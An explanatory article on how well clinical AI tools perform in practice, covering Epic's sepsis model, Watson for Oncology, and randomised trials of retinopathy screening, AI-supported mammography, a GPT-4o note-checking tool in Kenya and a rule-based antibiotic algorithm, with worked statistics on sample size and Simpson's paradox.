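Sepsis is an overwhelming reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Prompt antibiotics save lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. Epic, which supplies the electronic records of many American hospitals, offers a model that recalculates each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model adds up weighted items from the record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. Epic developed it using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

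Hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis prediction model before outsiders published a thorough test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, using an alarm threshold within the range Epic recommended.

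| Michigan hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. Many of the patients with sepsis it caught were already receiving antibiotics. Only 183 had sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly, about one for every 38 patients flagged. Doctors were already tired of computer warnings. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that physicians override about half the alerts they get from record systems, such as warnings about drug interactions.

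Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model to their own patients before using it. Raising the model's AUC above 0.63 would require changing the model itself or the information it receives, not just moving the threshold.

The table below puts the Michigan result beside the retinopathy results, using d′ and the toy clinic.

| System in everyday use | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | Toy error |
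|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's retinopathy program, Thailand | 91.4% | 95.4% | 3.1 | 6% |
| Google's retinopathy program, India (severe disease) | 97.0% | 96.4% | 3.7 | 3% |
| Retinopathy program, Punjab health centre | 78.9% | 98.1% | 2.9 | 7% |
| Epic's sepsis model, Michigan | 33% | 83% | 0.5 | 40% |

The gap is large, but the two tasks differ in more than their input. The retinopathy program detects damage already visible in the photograph, whereas the sepsis model has to predict an illness that may not have begun, which is generally harder. A fairer comparison would be between the sepsis model and a program that predicts from today's retinal photograph who will develop retinopathy next year.

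### What a record says about the doctor

Another problem with hospital records is that doctors create them while deciding what is wrong, which is mostly not true of retinal photographs. In *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests where the comparison was possible, the timing of the orders predicted survival better than the results did.

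This happens because doctors order tests when they are worried, and staff seldom wake a patient for a blood sample at four in the morning unless someone is very worried. An order in the record therefore reflects a judgement a doctor has already made. In the chest-pain case, the doctor ordered a second troponin test after hearing that the pain had begun only ninety minutes before. A model could learn that patients with two troponin orders have more heart attacks, and it would raise the patient's risk score before the second result came back. The score would be accurate but would give the doctor no new information.

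Such a score can still help an insurer forecast next year's deaths, because it reflects doctors' worries. Those worries do not help a model meant to warn doctors earlier, because it performs best after they have noticed the danger and worst in the patients they have overlooked, whose records are short. The violet ink on skin lesions similarly misled a melanoma program, because surgeons tend to mark the moles they suspect. The researchers could crop the ink out of a photograph, but a doctor's suspicions are harder to remove from a record because they determine which measurements exist.

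Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the sepsis model for this effect on about 77,000 later stays at Michigan. Its AUC was 0.62 when they counted every score up to the time the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before a doctor had shown suspicion, for example by ordering a blood culture, the model did no better than guessing, which means much of its small advantage had come from the doctors' own suspicion.

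Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company told hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. Each change addressed one of the criticisms. Local training also makes the model slightly different at each hospital, so a good result at one is weaker evidence that it will work at another. In 2024 the FDA authorised a different kind of sepsis aid, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, for patients whom a doctor already suspects of having an infection. It uses blood markers along with items from the record, and it openly takes the doctor's suspicion as its starting point.

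### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology was an earlier attempt to give advice from records and medical literature. IBM sold it to hospitals in several countries in the 2010s. A doctor entered a cancer patient's details, and the system ranked possible treatments. IBM trained it with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital.

Ross and Swetlitz (2018), in the STAT article *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments*, used internal IBM documents to describe how the system was trained. Engineers and doctors had trained it on synthetic cases, which are invented patients, instead of real patients' records. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. A few specialists for each cancer decided which treatment was correct, so the system learned the preferences of a small group at one hospital. One test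 case described a man with lung cancer who was already bleeding badly, and the system suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. The hospital said this was part of testing and did not involve a real patient.

No collection like Gulshan's graded photographs existed for cancer treatment, where the right answer depends on the patient's other illnesses, earlier drugs and wishes, and two good oncologists may choose differently.

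Watson for Oncology's advice also did not always suit other countries. Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China*, compared it with what doctors at a Chinese hospital had prescribed. The advice matched the prescriptions for 96% of patients with ovarian cancer but only 12% of those with stomach cancer. Stomach cancer is much more common in East Asia than in the United States, and East Asian doctors commonly treat it with different drugs. Agreement does not prove that either the software or the doctors were right. But a hospital that already follows international guidelines for ovarian cancer learns little from software that agrees with it, and it has reason to ignore the software's advice on stomach cancer if its own approach is well tested.

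IBM sold the main assets of its health division in 2022. Popular Science's *This AI is no doctor* describes the Watson health project as too impractical and inflexible to work at scale. Watson is poor evidence about today's language models, which learn from vastly more text and do not need invented cases to learn what a drug does. Newer systems may well share its difficulty with local practice, however, since doctors in different countries still treat the same cancer differently.

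### Observation without a comparison group

Observers can measure how many photographs a program rejects, how often an alarm is right and how many patients keep an appointment. Image programs are easier to audit in this way. Brant's team could send stored photographs to new ophthalmologists years later and get an independent judgment of the same images the program had analyzed. For sepsis, the Michigan team had to reconstruct the illness from the same records the model had used.

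The audit is even harder if the alarm works. If a doctor gives antibiotics because of an alarm and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm counts as false. An ignored alarm followed by sepsis counts as correct. A useful system can therefore look worse than a useless one that everyone ignores, unless researchers know what would have happened without the alarms.

Patient populations also change while a system is in use. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alarm because Covid-19 had filled the wards with feverish patients who set it off. Wong and colleagues found in a second study that the share of inpatients with an alarm rose from 9% to 21% across 24 American hospitals in the early weeks of the pandemic, even though the model had not changed. Conditions in a retinopathy program change more slowly, for example when an ageing population develops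 more cataracts or a clinic buys a different camera.

It is hard to judge the effects of AI by comparing people who use it with people who do not, because the groups differ in other ways. Wachter cites a survey of 6,726 Chinese radiologists in which burnout was 20% more common among those who used AI. The programs may have added work by flagging more things to check, or the busiest radiologists may have been the first to use them.

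The same doubt applies to the most encouraging results for record-based systems. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis alarm developed at Johns Hopkins University, in about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they had antibiotics, those whose doctor confirmed the alarm within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for how ill they were. The alarm may have saved lives by speeding up treatment. But doctors who respond quickly may also work on better-staffed wards or have patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat, and statistical adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

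Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis treated at two emergency departments in San Diego before and after the hospitals switched on a deep-learning alarm. The in-hospital death rate afterwards was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend. The period with the alarm lasted only about five months, so a change in staffing or in the mix of infections could account for part of the difference.

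## Randomised trials with patients

The studies of sepsis alarms were observational, but by late 2026 researchers had run randomised trials of programs that read images and of a language model that checks clinicians' notes. The results are clearer for the image programs, partly because of how success was defined in each trial.

### Eye examinations for young people with diabetes

Only 35 to 72% of young Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations that guidelines recommend. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could raise that rate. The trial, ACCESS, enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 who had not had an eye examination in the previous six months. The researchers randomly assigned 81 of them to have their photographs checked on the spot at the diabetes clinic by the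 retinopathy system from Abràmoff's trial. The other 83 got a referral to an eye specialist and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered.

Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group. The referral figure excludes one participant who had joined another eye study by mistake.

The 100% completion rate follows almost automatically from the design, because the examination consisted of a photograph taken while the patient was already in the clinic. Sending the photographs to a specialist elsewhere, as Thai clinics did before Google introduced its program, would probably have raised the completion rate too. Wolf and colleagues considered remote reading as the comparison but chose referral because it is standard care.

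The follow-up after the photograph is more informative. The system flagged 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compared this with 22% in the referral group, but those patients had no abnormal result to act on. Remote screening programmes are a closer comparison. Only 5 to 30% of their patients with an abnormal result see a specialist, and they usually wait days for that result. ACCESS therefore gives some support to the hope, which Yuan and Lee had called unproven, that an instant result makes people more likely to keep an appointment.

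Many of those appointments were unnecessary. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs estimated the system's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. By those figures, about 10 of the 81 had the disease and about 15 of the 25 alarms were false, so at least six of the 16 who saw a specialist had healthy retinas. The FDA has not cleared the system for this age group, and the trial was too short to measure whether it saved anyone's sight.

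### Mammography in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that service or to one in which an AI program gave each examination a risk score. The score determined whether one radiologist or two read the images, and the program also marked suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported service reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

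The program also helped them find more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI compared with 5.0 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. This alone does not show that women are better off, because some of the extra cancers might have been harmless or might have been found in time anyway. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening and which tend to be more aggressive.

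Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers wanted to show that AI did not make screening worse, and decided in advance to accept at most a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just below the 20% limit, so the trial met its goal, but it does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but the trial reported these counts only descriptively.

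The AI group's higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because a cancer found at screening raises it equally whether or not the cancer would ever have made the woman ill. Interval cancers are the ones that screening missed, so the AI group's 80.5% is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55). Most of the gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening. With as many interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of about 78%.

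Screening with the program found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The other extra cancers would have been found at the next screening or later, or never. According to Sánchez, none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers were treated.

In two colonoscopy trials, an AI program marked suspicious spots on the live camera picture while doctors looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In the first, with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the program and 40.4% without it. In the second, with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. Neither trial counted later cancers, and the gain in the smaller trial came mostly from adenomas under 10 mm. Relying on such programs may also make doctors worse at finding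 adenomas without them. In a before-and-after study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely, though other changes over the same months could have contributed.

In all these trials, the measured result followed the program's output by at most one or two steps. A program that examines a photograph completes an examination, and one that marks a tumour helps a radiologist find it. Doctors then gave ordinary care, which the trials did not change. ACCESS also had an easy comparison, since most of the young people in the referral group had no examination.

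### A language model that checks the notes

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in wealthy countries. In Kenya, clinical officers, who train for three years and then work for a year under supervision, provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers a tool called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works.

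The officer types into the patient's record as usual. Each time the officer moves on from an important field, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also sends fixed instructions, which include a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer may ignore, and red as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. An earlier version, which officers had to start with a click, was used in only about 60% of visits.

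The tool can prompt the next step in a work-up, but unlike MAI-DxO it does not run the work-up. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, took it for a cold until a yellow alert about his raised heart rate suggested checking his heart. Njeri heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool could raise the alert only because someone had measured and entered the heart rate.

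In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised officers rather than individual visits because an officer who used the tool in only some visits would carry what they learned from it into the others. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who telephoned them 3 and 14 days later knew which group the patients were in.

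The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This covered a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency department, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two of six family physicians independently judged each reported event without knowing the officer's group.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no effect. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other were admitted to hospital or died.

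### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw treatment failure rates favour care without AI but the adjusted odds ratio favours AI, so accounts of the trial can sound contradictory. NPR reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, while University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives failure rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

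Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the likely cause is that patients seen with and without AI were spread differently across the clinics. The share of a clinic's patients seen with AI depended on which officers worked there. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics than at others, perhaps because their patients are sicker, this imbalance can reverse the overall comparison. The table illustrates this with invented numbers in which AI lowers the failure rate by a fifth at each of two clinics.

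| Invented example | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with milder cases | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

AI looks worse in the bottom row only because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker people. Comparing patients within the same clinic avoids this problem, known as Simpson's paradox, so the adjusted figure is the better estimate.

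In a separate analysis, the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them. Overall, AI Consult may have prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more.

### Better notes and the same prescriptions

The tool did improve the written record. The family physicians rated 2,000 of the visits from the notes, and with AI the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. If half the notes without AI reached a given rating, about 63% of those with AI would reach it.

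The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of the model's responses definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4%. Since the advice was usually sound, most of the unjustified choices were probably failures to follow it fully. Officers who only partly follow a good alert may write a better note without changing what happens to the patient.

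Prescribing hardly changed. In the analysis of antibiotics, officers with AI prescribed them to 76% of patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, and officers without it to 79%. The groups also did not differ detectably in wrong prescriptions for malaria or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons were very small, with about 30 malaria prescriptions in each group, so only a very large effect would have shown. Officers with AI classed slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this was because the tool had recognised some patients as already diabetic.

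Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient in the AI group, which was more than the 4 cents per patient it cost to run the model. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

### The earlier study of the same tool

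The trial followed a study at the same network that had much more favourable results. In that study, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians who did not know about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666. The error rates in the table are calculated from the reductions reported for the study's main period.

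| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The study found no clear difference in how patients fared. When telephoned about a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. The two studies had similar results for patients, and in both, officers with the tool wrote notes that other doctors rated more highly.

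The raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the telephone felt better. Colds and stomach upsets usually pass whatever the officer prescribes. Some errors were omissions, such as missing advice about follow-up, which seldom make anyone ill within two weeks. If one in 14 of the treatment errors that the tool prevented would otherwise have led to a treatment failure, the failure rate in the later trial would have fallen from 2.0% to about 1.5%, which is compatible with the trial's adjusted result.

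Some of the measured improvement may also reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. The largest reduction was in errors of history-taking, where a rater cannot tell whether the officer asked more questions or wrote down more of the answers. The drop in treatment errors was even larger (19 to 22%) when language models graded the visits, but Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have learned to write in a way that suits a language model. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance, but such disagreement would tend to hide a real difference, not create one.

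The officers in the earlier study also had more encouragement. In its first month, when Penda offered training but no follow-up, the reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% and could have been due to chance. Managers then coached officers individually and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives, to test the tool under routine conditions. OpenAI funded the earlier study and helped analyse it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis.

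Two features of the trial may have narrowed the gap between its groups. Officers who had used AI Consult in the earlier study seemed to learn from it, since the share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the start fell from 45% to 35%. The trial began four days after that study ended, so some officers in the group without AI had probably already learned from the tool. Penda also had less room for gains than an ordinary clinic, because an older set of computerised reminders and other improvements had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

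Return visits are also an awkward measure of failure. In the earlier study, patients whose medicines a physician judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients given only appropriate medicines (12.3%). Some patients apparently come back, or go to another clinic, because they did not get the drug they expected. A tool that persuaded officers to withhold needless antibiotics could therefore raise the number of apparent failures.

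Two deaths in the earlier study show where the tool might matter most. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse saw an officer without access to AI Consult. The software, running silently for comparison, produced several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saw an officer who had access. The model recommended oxygen, but the officer may never have seen the recommendation because alerts did not always appear early in the study. Cases like these are too rare to noticeably change an average over thousands of visits.

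### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is and how much the treatment changes it. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of patients with the outcome in the two groups, then

patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor of 7.85 in the sample-size formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. In a network with 400,000 visits a year, a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% would be worthwhile, sparing about 2,000 patients a year from treatment failure. Detecting that fall takes about 10,800 patients per group.

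That figure assumes that patients are independent of one another, but patients who see the same officer are not, because a careful officer's patients all tend to do well. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the required number by 1.5, so that 90 patients of one officer count as 60 unrelated ones. This adjustment raises the figure to about 16,200 per group. They planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. With about 4,700 patients per group, it had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%.

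The next table applies the same formula to MASAI.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Needed per group | Enrolled per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI: cancers found at screening | 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 | about 45,000 | about 53,000 |
| MASAI: interval cancers | 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 | about 590,000 | about 53,000 |
| Kenya: treatment failure | 2.0% to 1.5% | about 16,200 | about 4,700 |

MASAI enrolled 53,000 women per group, which was enough to show that radiologists with AI find more cancers but not nearly enough to show that fewer women develop cancer between screenings. The image program met the same obstacle as the language model in Kenya. But MASAI had an intermediate result that most doctors value, a cancer confirmed by further tests. The intermediate result in Kenya was a better-rated note, which is much weaker evidence that patients benefited.

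Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior researcher, told NPR that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. A national screening programme can reach that many because it invites everyone in an age group and records their outcomes, whereas a network of primary care clinics would have to telephone them all. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham account that many primary care patients would recover with little treatment, so even a real improvement in clinicians' reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, among whom a missed diagnosis does the most harm.

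### Faster diagnoses and AI-written notes

Some trials of text systems have measured clinicians' work rather than patients' health. Prof. Valmed is a language model certified for sale in Europe for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a trial in which Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three written cases with or without Prof. Valmed. All three cases were rare inflammatory diseases, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists.

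Doctors with the software took an average of 94 seconds per case, and those without it took 206. Their first choice was right in 33.3% of cases with the software and 35.0% without. The software alone also scored 33.3%, so the doctors had little to gain from agreeing with it. It did make them more confident, and their confidence averaged 57% in answers that were right a third of the time. Saving nearly two minutes is useful if the doctor spends them with the patient, but a written case needs no examination, and in a clinic a quick wrong answer could delay the right one.

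Programs that draft visit notes could save time without offering a diagnosis. Agweyu and colleagues mention a Japanese pilot trial in which notes drafted by a language model and checked by a clinician were better than notes written by a clinician alone, with no loss of accuracy or efficiency. The trial measured the notes, so it doesn't show whether patients benefit. That depends on how clinicians use any time they save and whether a later doctor reads the better note.

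### A rule-based algorithm and antibiotics

The largest change in treatment came from software without machine learning. ePOCT+ is a rule-based tablet program that guides a nurse through a sick child's consultation, from the questions to the examination, the tests, a proposed diagnosis and a treatment. Clinics that use it also get equipment to measure blood oxygen, a test for anaemia, and a rapid test for C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation and can help the nurse decide whether a child needs an antibiotic.

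*Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 Rwandan health centres that used the ePOCT+ algorithm with 16 that did not. Nurses prescribed antibiotics in 24.5% of consultations with the algorithm and 70.5% without it. These figures cover only the consultations that nurses completed on the tablet. When the researchers assumed that nurses prescribed an antibiotic in every unfinished consultation, the rates were 43.3% and 80.0%, which is still a large drop. Among completed consultations, 14.0% of children had not improved a week later with the algorithm and 12.8% without it, a difference within the margin the researchers had set.

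The researchers had not assigned the centres at random, so differences between the children may have affected the safety results. Children at the ePOCT+ centres were about twice as likely to be admitted to hospital within a week (1.9% against 1.1%). Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that these children were sicker to begin with, because they saw no clear increase in admissions among completed consultations when the other 16 centres later adopted the algorithm. But among all the children they followed up, admissions at those 16 centres also rose by about a third. More children who needed hospital care may have been admitted because their low oxygen was detected, or some may have needed the antibiotic they did not get.

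*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* reports more reassuring results from a randomised trial of the same algorithm in Tanzania, covering more than 44,000 consultations at 40 primary care facilities. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of consultations with ePOCT+ and 70.1% with usual care. Children recovered equally well, and the two groups did not differ in deaths or in later hospital admissions without a referral.

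Antibiotic prescribing is a favourable outcome for a trial because it is common and the software acts on it directly. ePOCT+ also came with new tests and with mentors who reviewed each clinic's prescribing, so neither study isolates the effect of the rules. AI Consult offered advice without a new test. Penda's developers had found that in early versions the advice often came after the officer had told the patient the next steps, and officers were reluctant to go back on what they had said. The developers moved the alerts earlier in the visit, but in the trial most patients with a fever still went home with an antibiotic.
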